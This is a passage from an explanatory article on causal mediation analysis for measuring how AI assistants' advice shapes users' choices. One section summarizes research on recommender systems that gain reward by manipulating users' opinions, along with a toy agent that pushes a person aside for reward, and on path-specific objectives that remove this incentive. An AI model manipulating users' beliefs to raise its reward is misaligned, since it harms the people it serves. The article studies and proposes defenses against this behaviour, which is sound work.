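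The Shapley value would also give a single answer for the bookshop. Content adds 9 points if it comes first and 21 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 15 points. Delivery adds 14 or 26, so its share is 20. The shares add up to 35 only because the rule gives each side half of the 12-point interaction. No remedy would remove 15 points, so the number is less useful to a regulator than the separate figures.

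Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the decomposition to assign blame. A clinician may reasonably be expected to foresee what a drug will do to a patient, but not how an unfamiliar AI will react later. On this view, the clinician in the example bears 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10. This implies that the AI's later responses account for the other 26.5%, and the clinician's own later decisions for about 19%. This is a sensible use of the method, but the figures are misleadingly precise because they all depend on unverifiable assumptions about one simulated patient.

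In an experiment closer to ordinary advice, a language model acted as a planner and told two software agents which objects to fetch and where to deliver them. When the researchers made one agent disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the effect on the total reward passed partly through later decisions and partly through the environment. When they instead made the planner ask for the green object, the total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the agent that received the instruction, because the planner could only give instructions and could not act on the environment itself.

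The same is true of a chatbot that only advises people. If a patient asks it about a medicine and then decides whether to take it, the advice affects the patient's health entirely through that decision. Splitting the effect between later decisions and the environment is informative when an AI can act without a person, as in the sepsis simulation. For pure advice, the result of that split is known in advance, so it is again more useful to ask what in the advice changed the decision.

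Both papers rely on knowing how each party would act in situations that never arose. This is easier to find out for software than for people. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that changes one step of an AI agent's run and then has the agent redo every later decision, as many times as the researcher wants. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) avoids replay by estimating the effects of single decisions from randomized runs. Researchers cannot return a clinician to the same moment with no memory of what followed, so *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), which models people who decide step by step with AI support, treats the human's policy as unknown. Investigators of a real hospital case would have to estimate that policy from past decisions, and their estimate of the clinician-specific effect could be no better than their estimate of the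 policy.

### The user's opinion as the mediator

Other researchers treat the user's mental state as the mediator and ask what an AI system could gain by changing it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks. A click is a choice, so this resembles the bookshop with belief as the mediator. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, because posts can change opinions, which affect later clicks. The designers want the system to match posts to the user's interests, but not to get clicks by making the user more extreme or more predictable.

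The paper's central concept is the instrumental control incentive. Let O(d) be the opinion the user would form after seeing posts d. Let U(O(d)) be the reward if the user had that opinion but the system still showed the posts its own policy selects. The system has an instrumental control incentive over the opinion if, under every policy that maximizes its expected reward,

E[U(O(d))] ≠ E[U]

for some choice of posts d, given what the system knows when it decides. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is a natural indirect effect from posts to reward through opinion. An earlier paper, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, had stated the same equivalence in a footnote. In this work the natural indirect effect describes a motive. It shows whether a system that pursues its reward well has anything to gain by changing the user, whereas a mediation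 study estimates how much users actually changed.

A causal diagram is enough to check whether such an incentive is possible. There must be a path of arrows from the system's decision to the variable, and another from the variable to the reward. The user's opinions after seeing the posts meet this condition, but their earlier opinions do not, because the system cannot affect them. Designers can easily apply the test before a system is built because it requires no numbers, but for the same reason they cannot use it to determine whether the incentive is strong or negligible.

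An incentive is also different from an effect and from an intention. A system may change opinions as a side effect even if it gains nothing from the change. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) relates intention to a system's reasons for choosing its policy, while an incentive concerns whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over the variable.

Everitt and colleagues suggest breaking the path from opinion to reward. The designers could reward the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones, using a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's mind would then not increase the reward. The prediction must not include the effect of earlier posts, so the designers might train the model on posts that users saw one at a time. Carey and colleagues warn that if another variable in the reward is a close proxy for the user's opinion, the system may learn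 the same manipulative behaviour by pursuing that variable.

### Training on the direct effect alone

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this remedy into a general method. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. A user's political opinions are an example, since few people would want a company to specify the correct ones. The method gives the system no credit for reward gained by changing opinions, and it does not reward or punish any particular opinion.

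Let Z be the delicate variable, *a* the action under evaluation and *a*₀ a default action. The system maximizes

E[U(a, Z(a₀))] − E[U(a₀)]

This is the natural direct effect of the action on the reward. In the bookshop with belief as the mediator, an assistant trained this way would be rewarded for raising picks from 23% to 28%, but not for the 30 points that came from convincing people, because its reward would be calculated using the beliefs users would have held if it had stayed neutral.

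In a toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream, and a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects a reward of 10. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long way for a reward of 1, because its objective counts the person as still on the path even after a push. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. It responds to changes in the delicate variable, here the person's position, but gains no reward by causing them.

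Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method in a content-recommendation simulation that other researchers had built. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a probability of clicking on each type of article, and a click earns the system a reward of 1. Users who click return more often. The simulation also assumes that all users become more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing recommendation systems replace the worst ones, which favours systems that have made their users more predictable.

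The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the systems to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. To score a system, they replaced the users' actual preferences with an estimate of what those preferences would have been without its influence. They obtained the estimate in three ways:

- **Fixed state.** Preferences stay as they were at the start.
- **State baseline.** Each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more attractive at every step.
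- **Policy baseline.** A parallel simulation shows how preferences would have developed if the system had recommended articles at random.

All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy or appreciably changing how loyalty developed. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. No version added more than 15% to training time.

But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users come to like what they see. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeat the same topics. The objective removed the reward for changing people but did not prevent the change. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition, stability, which requires that influence nobody is aiming for be unlikely to do harm. They admit that their simulation fails this condition and that proving stability for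 a real system is an open problem.

### What the designer has to know

The method needs a causal diagram that separates the delicate variable from everything the system may freely affect. Everitt and colleagues note that some arrows in the diagram follow from the system's design, since its builders know what it observes and what earns a reward. The design does not determine the arrows between variables inside the user. Farquhar and colleagues concede that in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables.

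A designer must also observe the delicate variable, at least in part, and predict how it would have developed under the default. Beliefs are hard to observe, and the prediction faces the same obstacle as agent-specific effects, because beyond a single step no experiment can identify the path-specific effect. This problem disappears in a simulation, where the programmer knows the mechanism, but a company with real users would have to approximate.

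An approximation is less damaging in training than in measurement. If the substituted preferences do not depend on the system's actions, the training objective creates no incentive to manipulate preferences, even when the substitute is inaccurate. A company could therefore use a crude estimate to train a safer recommender, but it could not use the same estimate to tell a regulator how many clicks came from changed opinions.

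Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision. This is especially hard for AI advice, because good advice often works by changing beliefs. A user who learns that a book is out of date may have good reason to choose another. An objective that ignored every effect through belief would reward the assistant no more for telling the truth than for giving a misleading warning. The method is therefore better suited to a recommender meant to serve existing tastes than to an adviser meant to inform, unless the designer can separate the beliefs an adviser should change from those it should leave alone.

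The choice of mediator therefore has to follow from the question:

| Mediator | Question it answers | What "direct" then means |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of the advice text, such as a warning | How much of the change came from this part of what the assistant wrote? | The badge, the layout and every other difference in the text |
| The user's beliefs about the options | How much of the change came from users thinking differently about the books? | Choosing differently with the same beliefs |
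| The user's trust in the assistant | How much of the change came from users trusting the assistant more or less? | Everything that works at unchanged trust, including new information |
| Later human decisions, when the outcome lies beyond the choice | How much of the effect on the patient came from the clinician acting differently? | The effect on the patient with the clinician's actions unchanged |

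## When can the division be computed from data, and how does a hidden confounder spoil it?

In the bookshop, 37% of users would pick the promoted book if they saw the badge but heard only the warnings that the neutral assistant would have given. That figure came from invented probabilities, and no ordinary trial puts users in that position. Pearl's 2001 paper gives conditions under which the natural effects are still identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine a single value for each.

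### Pearl's theorem

The missing quantity can be broken into pieces:

E[Y(x, M(x\*))] = Σ E[Y(x, m) | M(x\*) = m, w] · P(M(x\*) = m | w) · P(w)

Here x\* is the reference setting and x is the setting compared with it. The sum runs over every value m of the mediator and every value w of W, a set of user characteristics that neither the setting nor the mediator affects, such as reading tastes recorded beforehand. The second factor is easy to learn because it is how often users of type w hear a warning in the reference setting. The first factor is the average choice, in the promoting setting, of the users whom the neutral assistant would have warned. It is difficult to learn because data from the promoting setting don't show which users those are.

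Theorem 1 in Pearl's paper removes the difficulty by assuming that, for all x and m,

Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x\*) | W

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among users with the same W, knowing whether the neutral assistant would have warned someone must tell us nothing about how that person would choose in a given setting with a given warning. If so, the average for the unmarked group equals the average for all users of type w, and

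NDE = Σ {E[Y(x, m) | w] − E[Y(x\*, m) | w]} · P(M(x\*) = m | w) · P(w)

Every term on the right can now be estimated by experiment. Randomizing both the setting and the warning gives the averages in the braces, and randomizing the setting alone gives the frequency of warnings. Theorem 4 gives the matching result for the indirect effect, with x and x\* exchanged in the condition.

Researchers can rarely randomize the mediator, so Theorem 2 covers studies without that experiment. It keeps the independence condition and also requires that researchers can recover the same averages and frequencies from ordinary data.

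### Four requirements and one formula

Applied work usually breaks these conditions into four requirements, which Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, state in plain terms. Once the analysis takes the measured characteristics C into account, there must be:

1. no remaining confounding of the setting and the choice,
2. no remaining confounding of the setting and the mediator,
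3. no remaining confounding of the mediator and the choice, and
4. no confounder of the mediator and the choice that the setting itself changes, whether or not anyone measured it.

A controlled direct effect needs only the first and third. Both kinds of effect also require that a warning have the same effect whether the assistant produced it unprompted or a researcher inserted it, and that every kind of user have some chance of each mediator value in each setting.

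When all of this holds, the natural effects follow from averages and frequencies that anyone can read off the data:

NDE = Σ {E[Y | X=1, m, c] − E[Y | X=0, m, c]} · P(m | X=0, c) · P(c)

NIE = Σ E[Y | X=0, m, c] · {P(m | X=1, c) − P(m | X=0, c)} · P(c)

These two lines are the mediation formula. The first takes the difference in outcome between the settings at each value of the mediator and weights it by how common that value is in the neutral setting. The second keeps the neutral setting's outcome at each value and changes only how common each value is. For the bookshop, where C is unnecessary, the formula gives the same 14 and 9 points as before, using only observed frequencies.

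### Sequential ignorability

Many papers state the requirements under a different name. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, call their version sequential ignorability and set it out in two steps:

{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C

Imai and colleagues prove that the mediation formula is correct under two conditions. First, among users with the same characteristics, all of which must predate the setting, the setting must be as good as random. Second, among users with the same characteristics and the same setting, the mediator must be as good as random. They also prove that in a trial with a randomized setting, these two conditions together are equivalent to Pearl's conditions for both effects.

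They prefer their wording because a researcher can more easily judge whether a mediator is as good as random than whether two potential outcomes are independent. That is true, but the wording makes it easy to miss that x′ may differ from x in the second line. That line therefore still connects a user's choice in one setting with the mediator the same user would have in the other.

In the 2014 article, Pearl objects that sequential ignorability is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The characteristics may come after the setting as long as the setting does not affect them, and different sets of characteristics can adjust for different confounders. The natural effects may even be identifiable when the setting is not as good as random. These relaxations are valuable in observational studies but matter less to a company that can assign its assistant's settings at random, because all of them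 still require that the reply and the choice have no hidden common cause.

The term "sequential ignorability" has several meanings. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2018) use it for Pearl's independence condition alone. An older usage, which Imai and colleagues discuss, also allows the analyst to adjust for confounders that arise after treatment. Imai and colleagues' own version forbids this. When that adjustment is needed, the natural effects are not identifiable without a further assumption.

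### What randomizing the setting leaves open

Randomizing the setting ensures that the first two requirements hold, because a coin toss has no common cause with anything, but it does not ensure the third. The formula compares users across settings who had the same mediator value, and these users are not a random sample of either group. As Pearl explains, adjusting for the mediator only matches people with equal values and does not switch off the route through it. This matching can create correlations that the randomization had removed.

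In many trials, a researcher can hope that common causes of the mediator and the outcome are few and weak. That hope is less reasonable when the advice comes from a chatbot. A user's prompt reveals what the user wants, how much they know and how close they are to buying. The assistant adapts its reply to all of this to be useful, and the same factors also affect the user's choice. A printed leaflet, by contrast, has the same text for every reader. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations has even more to adapt to.

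### A content effect out of nothing

An invented case shows how much damage this can do. Half of the bookshop's users are eager: they already want something like the promoted book, and their prompts show it. Let M now be 1 if the reply gives reasons to buy that book. The assistant gives such reasons more often to eager users, and more often in the promoting setting:

| | Not eager | Eager |
|---|---|---|
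| Reply gives reasons, neutral setting | 10% | 30% |
| Reply gives reasons, promoting setting | 50% | 90% |
| User picks the book, in either setting and with any reply | 20% | 60% |

In the last and most important row, only eagerness affects the choice. Neither the badge nor the reasons affect it, so every direct and indirect effect is zero.

A researcher who randomizes the setting but does not measure eagerness sees different numbers:

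| Setting | Reply | Share of that setting's users | Eager users among them | Pick the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | No reasons | 80% | 43.8% | 37.5% |
| Neutral | Reasons | 20% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Promoting | No reasons | 30% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Promoting | Reasons | 70% | 64.3% | 45.7% |

In both settings 40% of users pick the book, so the researcher correctly finds a total effect of zero. But in the neutral setting, users who receive reasons pick the book 12.5 percentage points more often than those who don't, and the promoting setting raises the share who receive reasons by 50 points. The mediation formula therefore gives a natural indirect effect of 0.5 × 12.5 = +6.25 points. Since the total effect is zero, the corresponding direct effect is −6.25 points.

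That −6.25 is the total direct effect, in Robins and Greenland's sense, because the pure indirect effect came first. In the other order, the formula gives a pure direct effect of −9.5 points and a total indirect effect of +9.5. Reporting both orders is good practice, but here both answers are wrong, and the difference between them would look like an interaction between badge and reasons.

The column of eager users shows the source of the error. Because of randomization, eager users make up half of each setting. But among users who received no reasons, 43.8% are eager in the neutral setting and only 16.7% in the promoting one. The promoting assistant gives reasons to nearly every eager user, so few remain in the group without reasons. The formula treats this difference between the groups' users as an effect of the badge.

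A regulator that trusted the result would conclude that the assistant's arguments increase sales of the book while the badge discourages buyers. It might then restrict the arguments, and sales would not change. A larger sample would not correct the error, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around +6.25. The error can also go in the opposite direction, for example when users who lean towards a rival book hear more warnings.

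Measuring eagerness fully corrects the estimate. Whatever the setting and the reply, 20% of users who are not eager pick the book, as do 60% of eager users. Every difference in the formula is therefore zero, so both effects are zero.

### How far would recording the prompt help?

Researchers seldom measure eagerness, but a chatbot's logs contain a substitute that is almost as good, the inputs the system received. A user's inclinations can affect the assistant's first reply only through these inputs, which include the prompt and perhaps a stored history, a location or an uploaded file. If a researcher compares only cases with identical inputs, any remaining variation in the reply within one setting comes from the random sampling by which a language model picks its words. That randomness is unrelated to the user, so within such a group the reply is as good as random, and Pearl's independence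 condition holds as well.

A company is in an unusually strong position because it has, at least in principle, a complete record of what shaped the first reply. A psychologist who studies how a news story changes attitudes has no such record of what shaped each viewer's attitude.

Using the record is harder because few users type exactly the same prompt. The researcher has to group similar prompts, and a group may still contain users who differ in eagerness. Suppose readers label each prompt as eager or not, and are right for 80% of users of each kind, while the assistant responds to cues that the readers miss. Applying the mediation formula within the labelled groups still gives a content effect of 4.2 points, so the labels have removed only a third of the error. With 95% accuracy, 1.3 points remain. Adjusting for a rough summary of the prompt is worthwhile, but researchers who write "we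 controlled for the prompt" may have removed anywhere from a little of the error to nearly all of it.

Selecting a mediator raises a second problem. The argument above works when the mediator is the whole reply. If it is one feature of the reply, such as a warning, the random draw that produced the warning may also have produced a sharper tone, which may affect the person's choice. Using the whole reply as the mediator avoids this, but the two settings will hardly ever produce the same reply, so the data will contain few matching replies to compare.

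The user must also write the prompt before seeing anything that differs between the settings. If the badge is already on the screen while the user types, it may change the prompt. Every message after the first reply has the same problem, because the assistant has helped to shape it.

### An assumption about two worlds at once

The condition in Pearl's theorem, Y(x, m) ⊥ M(x\*), is known as the cross-world assumption when x and x\* differ. It concerns a person's choice in the promoting setting and their mediator in the neutral setting, and no trial can observe both for the same person. Randomizing the mediator as well does not help, because researchers then learn how users choose when warnings are assigned to them, but not which users the neutral assistant would have warned on its own.

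Changing a few details of the original bookshop example, with its warnings, shows what can go wrong. Suppose half of the users write bluntly. The neutral assistant warns 40% of the blunt users and nobody else, so it still warns 20% of users overall. The promoting assistant follows a script and warns 80% of each group. Bluntness makes no difference to the choice of book in the neutral setting, or among unwarned users in the promoting setting. But blunt users distrust a warning that appears beside a badge. Among users warned in the promoting setting, 45% of the blunt ones and 85% of the others pick the promoted book, an average of 65%.

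Every frequency is the same as in the original shop, and an experiment that randomized both the badge and the warning would give the same four averages. Within each setting, nothing confounds the warning and the choice, because bluntness affects only the warning in the neutral setting and only the choice in the promoting setting. But now every user the neutral assistant would have warned is blunt. With the badge and the neutral assistant's warnings, 36% of blunt users and 30% of the others would pick the book, or 33% overall. The natural direct effect is therefore 33 − 23 = 10 points, but the formula still gives 14.

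Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe a medical case with this structure. Knee surgery improves quality of life, partly by letting people walk faster. They imagine a gene that damages the knee joint, and so slows walking, only in people who keep their natural knee. The gene also worsens scarring, but only in people who have surgery. There is no confounder either with surgery or without it, yet the gene links walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery.

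Andrews and Didelez show that the cross-world assumption is equivalent to the fourth requirement in the list above only under a particular reading of causal diagrams, though researchers often treat the two as the same. In Pearl's reading, each variable depends on its direct causes and an error term, and all the error terms are independent. Under this reading, the assumption fails only if the setting changes a confounder. The epidemiologist James Robins reads the same diagrams more cautiously, as claims about one setting at a time, and under his reading the assumption does not follow from the diagram. Two researchers can therefore agree on every arrow in a diagram and still disagree about whether the natural effects are identifiable.

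Andrews and Didelez ran the knee example through 327,680 combinations of parameters. With a yes-or-no outcome and values they considered plausible, the formula missed the true effects by at most 4 percentage points, although in the worst cases this was almost 70% of the effect. With deliberately extreme values, the error reached 18 points. For AI advice, an ordinary common cause seems the more pressing danger, since every prompt could introduce one. A cross-world confounder has to switch from affecting the mediator to affecting the choice when the setting changes.

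No data could ever confirm or refute the assumption. Naimi and colleagues go further and argue that the natural effects do not correspond to any action anyone could take. Their example is hormone therapy, which leads to more medical supervision, and so to more mammograms and more detected breast cancer. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it cannot give untreated women exactly the mammograms each would have had under treatment. They recommend controlled direct effects instead.

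The objection is convincing for mammograms and for mediators such as a user's beliefs, but weaker for text written by software. In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) ask what extra information would allow a quantity like Y(1, M(0)) to be formulated in a single world. They propose a marker, fixed beforehand, of what each person's mediator would be in the reference setting, though they do not claim that such markers are available in most applications. A chatbot's owner can come close to having one by also sending a user's first prompt to the neutral version and recording the reply, which will vary somewhat from run to run. The owner could even show that reply beside the badge, and such an experiment would not need the cross-world assumption.

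### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

If a study ended without recording a confounder, a researcher can still use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong the confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Readers can compare that figure with what they know about the subject, though the analysis does not estimate the confounder's actual strength.

The sensitivity analysis by Imai and colleagues uses two linear regressions, one of the mediator on the setting and one of the choice on the setting and the mediator. Each has an error term for everything the regression leaves out, and the sensitivity parameter ρ is the correlation between the two error terms. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. A confounder such as eagerness, which raises both the mediator and the choice, makes ρ positive. Imai and colleagues prove that any value of ρ between −1 and 1 fits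 the data equally well, and that without a limit on ρ the indirect effect could be any number. The researcher therefore recalculates the effect for a range of values of ρ and reports the value at which the effect is zero.

They applied the method to an experiment on news framing. In 1997 three political scientists showed 136 students one of two local news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free speech issue, the other as a threat to public order. The public-order report seemed to lower tolerance of the Klan by making students care more about order. The estimated indirect effect was −0.51 on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.97 to −0.05). The estimate stays negative unless ρ is below −0.68, but the interval starts to include zero at −0.49.

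The obvious confounder was political ideology. Conservative students may care more about order and, in some cases, also be more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. This would make ρ positive, which cannot reverse the sign of the estimate, so the direction of the result is fairly safe from confounding by ideology. However, the researchers randomized only the report, and the analysis does not account for confounders that the report itself changed.

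In the invented case of the eager users, by contrast, the linear method gives a content effect of 8.1 points, which vanishes when ρ is only 0.14. An indirect effect vanishes when ρ equals the correlation between the mediator and the choice after removing the influence of the setting from each. Eagerness produces exactly this correlation, and so the whole content effect, even though it explains only about 17% of the variation in the choice and 12% of the variation in the reply that remain after accounting for the setting.

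### Bounds and E-values

The analysis based on ρ needs a linear model. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, avoid this by describing the confounder with two ratios. They express the natural direct effect as a ratio of probabilities, so that 1 means no effect. The first ratio, *a*, is the most by which the hidden factor can multiply the probability of the choice, among users in the compared setting with the same mediator value. The second, *b*, measures the imbalance that matching on the mediator creates. It is the most by which users with some value of the hidden factor can be more common in the compared setting than in the reference setting, again among users with the same mediator value. The two combine into a bounding factor:

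BF = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The true direct effect is at least the estimated one divided by BF. This bound works best for estimates above 1, so for the eager users we can swap the labels and treat promoting as the reference setting. Moving to the neutral setting while keeping the promoting assistant's replies then appears to raise picks from 40% to 46.25%, a ratio of 1.156.

Someone who knew about eagerness could work out both numbers. Eager users are three times as likely to pick the book, so *a* is 3. Among users who received no reasons, 43.8% are eager in the neutral setting and 16.7% in the promoting one, so *b* is about 2.6. BF is then 1.70, and the true ratio could be as low as 1.156 / 1.70 = 0.68. Because this is below 1, eagerness could explain the entire apparent direct effect, and in fact it does.

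A researcher who cannot name the confounder can report a threshold instead. To explain away an estimated ratio R, both *a* and *b* must exceed R, and the larger of them must exceed

R + √(R(R − 1))

For the eager users the threshold, called an E-value, is 1.156 + √(1.156 × 0.156) = 1.58. VanderWeele and Ding introduced E-values for confounding between a treatment and an outcome in *Sensitivity analysis in observational research*. The mediational version applies the idea to confounding between a mediator and an outcome. A high E-value means only a strong confounder could account for the result.

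Ding and VanderWeele work through a study of genetic variants that seem to raise the risk of lung cancer by some route other than smoking. The estimated direct effect is a ratio of 1.72, which gives a threshold of 2.83, and the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.34, gives a threshold of 2.02. They regard confounding of that strength as fairly substantial. The variants also have little influence on smoking, which helps their case because a weak link between exposure and mediator keeps *b* small. A promoting assistant lacks this advantage because its owner designed the setting to change the replies.

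Randomized trials can also have low E-values. *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours* reports a trial among Australian adolescents, randomized by school. The largest E-value was just under 2, for the direct effect on tobacco use. The other significant effects had E-values between 1.29 and 1.57, so a fairly weak common cause of the mediators and the behaviour could explain them. Small effects always have low E-values, even in careful studies, and many effects of AI advice are likely to be small.

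An E-value is easy to misread because whether a value such as 1.58 is reassuring depends on which confounders are plausible in the case at hand. It might be reassuring for a gene and a disease, but it isn't for a shop assistant's reply and a purchase, because the user's prior wish for the book probably affects both by more than a factor of 1.58.

### Bounds without the cross-world assumption

Another set of bounds drops only the cross-world assumption. It keeps the first three requirements, so it doesn't account for an unmeasured common cause such as eagerness. Andrews and Didelez give the formula for the case where the setting, mediator and choice each take two values, and the original bookshop example shows how it works.

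The unknown is the share of users who would pick the book with the badge present and the neutral assistant's warnings. In the neutral setting, 80% of users hear no warning. With the badge and no warning, 30% of all users would pick the book. The users who belong to both groups can be at most 30% of the total, and they must be at least 80 + 30 − 100 = 10%. The other 20% of users do hear a warning in the neutral setting, and 65% of all users would pick the book with both badge and warning. The overlap here is at most 20% and may be zero. Altogether, the unknown share lies between 10% and 50%. Subtracting the 23% who pick the book in the neutral setting gives

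−13 points ≤ NDE ≤ 27 points

This range includes the formula's 14 points, the 10 points from the shop with blunt users, and zero. So without the cross-world assumption, we could not tell whether the natural direct effect is positive, even with perfect data from an experiment on both badge and warning. For the eager users, measuring eagerness and repeating the calculation within each group gives a range from −20 to +20 points, while the true effect is zero.

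Nabi and Benkeser note that these simple bounds are not always the tightest possible, and that further assumptions can narrow them. In the bookshop example, one such assumption could be that the promoting assistant warns everyone whom the neutral one would have warned. Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting the bounds whenever possible, because their width shows how much a precise answer depends on the cross-world assumption rather than on the data.

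The correlation method and Ding and VanderWeele's bounds both treat the hidden confounder as something the setting did not affect, such as a taste the user already had. This limits their use in longer conversations, because a user's second message is a response to what the assistant has just written, so the setting can affect it.

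## What can be estimated when the AI changes what the user says next?

Many conversations with an assistant do not end after one reply. Suppose a bookshop user reads the first reply, writes again, and gets a second reply before choosing. The diagram now includes these routes:

- setting → first reply → user's next message
- user's next message → second reply → choice
- user's next message → choice

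The setting also affects the second reply directly, because the same assistant writes it, and affects the choice through the badge. Strictly speaking, the interest behind the message affects the choice, and the message only records that interest.

Let L be 1 if the user's message asks about a rival book, and let M be 1 if the second reply warns against that book. L affects both the warning and the choice, so it confounds the relationship between them. Unlike the eagerness in the earlier example, L is also affected by the setting, which makes it an intermediate confounder. Randomizing the setting cannot prevent this confounding, because L arises after the coin toss.

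### Why neither ignoring the message nor adjusting for it works

*Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* explains that ignoring an intermediate confounder leaves the mediator and the outcome confounded, while treating it as an ordinary confounder is also wrong, because the exposure affects it. Some invented numbers show how large the errors can be:

| | Neutral | Promoting |
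|---|---|---|
| User asks about the rival | 40% | 60% |
| Second reply warns a user who asked | 80% | 90% |
| Second reply warns a user who did not ask | 20% | 40% |
| Picks the promoted book: did not ask, warned or not | 30% | 40% |
| Picks the promoted book: asked, no warning | 10% | 10% |
| Picks the promoted book: asked, warning | 35% | 60% |

Overall, 30% of users pick the promoted book in the neutral setting and 49% in the promoting setting, so the total effect is 19 percentage points. Assume the researcher has logged every message and nothing else confounds the variables. Here, "indirect effect" means the version with the badge in place, which Robins and Greenland would call the total indirect effect.

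The indirect effect through the warning can't be calculated correctly from the log. Leaving the user's message out of the mediation formula gives 5.6 points, which is wrong. Adjusting for the message as though it were a fixed trait, with equal numbers of users in each setting, gives 2.5 points, which is also wrong. With that adjustment, the direct and indirect parts add up to only 17.5 points, because comparing users who sent the same message leaves out any effect the setting had by changing the message.

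### The recanting witness

The natural indirect effect depends on E[Y(1, M(0))], the share of users who would pick the book in the promoting setting with the warnings they would have received in the neutral one. In the promoting setting, a user sends the message L(1). But the neutral assistant's warning would have been a response to L(0), the message the same user would have sent to it. The calculation therefore needs both messages from one person:

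E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y | X=1, l, m] · P(m | X=0, l′) · P(L(1)=l, L(0)=l′)

The sum runs over both possible messages and both values of the warning. The log gives the first two factors. It also shows that 60% of users ask about the rival in the promoting setting and 40% in the neutral one, but not how much these groups overlap. If everyone who would ask in the neutral setting would also ask in the promoting one, E[Y(1, M(0))] is 40%, the indirect effect is 9 points, and the direct effect is 10 points. If the groups do not overlap at all, E[Y(1, M(0))] is 28%, the indirect effect is 21 points, and the direct effect is −2 points.

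Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, derived graphical conditions under which researchers can identify the effect along chosen routes. A variable like the user's message is called a "recanting witness" because it has to take one value along one route and a different value along another. When there is such a variable, researchers can't identify the effect even under the strongest form of the cross-world assumption, in which the error terms of all variables are independent.

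Extra assumptions can make the indirect effect identifiable. As Nabi and Benkeser explain, the overlap is known if the setting can push the message in only one direction. In the bookshop, this means the promoting assistant never discourages a question about the rival, which gives the 9-point answer. But a first reply that criticizes the rival could make some users curious and leave others with no need to ask. The indirect effect is also identifiable if the warning has the same average effect whatever the user asked. That is even less plausible here, since a warning about a rival matters mostly to people who are considering that rival.

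### Treating the conversation as one mediator

A simpler solution is to treat the user's message (L) and the second reply (M) together as the mediator. No intermediate confounder then remains between them and the choice. *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (Loh, Moerkerke and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, treating every confounder that arises after treatment as another mediator.

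In the bookshop, 44% of users would pick the book if they saw the badge but had the whole conversation they would have had in the neutral setting. The direct effect is therefore 14 points, and 5 points pass through the conversation. This split is reasonable for an owner who wants to know how much the badge achieves without changing the conversation, but it does not separate the effect of what the assistant wrote from the effect of what the user asked.

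Loh and colleagues recover some of the detail by defining a separate effect for each mediator. They shift one mediator to its distribution under treatment and leave the others at their distributions under control. These separate effects need not add up to the joint effect, partly because treatment can change how the mediators relate to one another. For instance, a promoting assistant might become better at aiming its warnings at users who ask about a rival, and neither the separate effect of the questions nor that of the warnings would include this improvement. The method allows the mediators to share hidden causes, as long as none of those causes also affects the choice.

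### Following the routes that remain identifiable

A path-specific effect is the effect along some routes in the diagram and not others. The effect along setting → second reply → choice, leaving out the user's message, is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))]

Here each user sends the message they would send in the promoting setting, and the neutral assistant answers it. No user sends two different messages, so the recanting witness problem does not arise. In the bookshop, 46% of users would pick the book under this arrangement, and the effect is 3 points. The owner could check the 46% directly by having the promoting assistant write the first reply and the neutral assistant write the second, with the badge on the page throughout.

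Adding the badge first, then the change in the user's message, then the change in the second reply gives a full account of the 19 points:

| Change | Effect | What it tells the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Badge, with the neutral conversation | 14 points | What the promotion achieves without changing the conversation |
| User's message changes | 2 points | What it achieves by changing what users ask, including the warnings those questions bring |
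| Second reply to the same message changes | 3 points | What it achieves by answering the same question differently |

The 2 points cannot be divided further. Asking about a rival makes users less likely to pick the promoted book, but it also prompts more warnings. The extra warnings could add 6 points while the questions themselves subtract 4, or they could add 18 while the questions subtract 16, and the log is consistent with both.

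*Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) focuses on the effect that runs through the chosen mediator but not through the recanting witness, on the grounds that researchers are typically not interested in routes through the witness. This may be fair in medicine, where the witness is often a side effect that complicates the analysis, but for a chatbot the omitted route could be the most important. When an assistant raises a doubt, waits for the user to ask about it, and then answers with a warning, it influences the choice through the user's question, and the 3-point effect excludes that influence.

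### Drawing the mediator by lot

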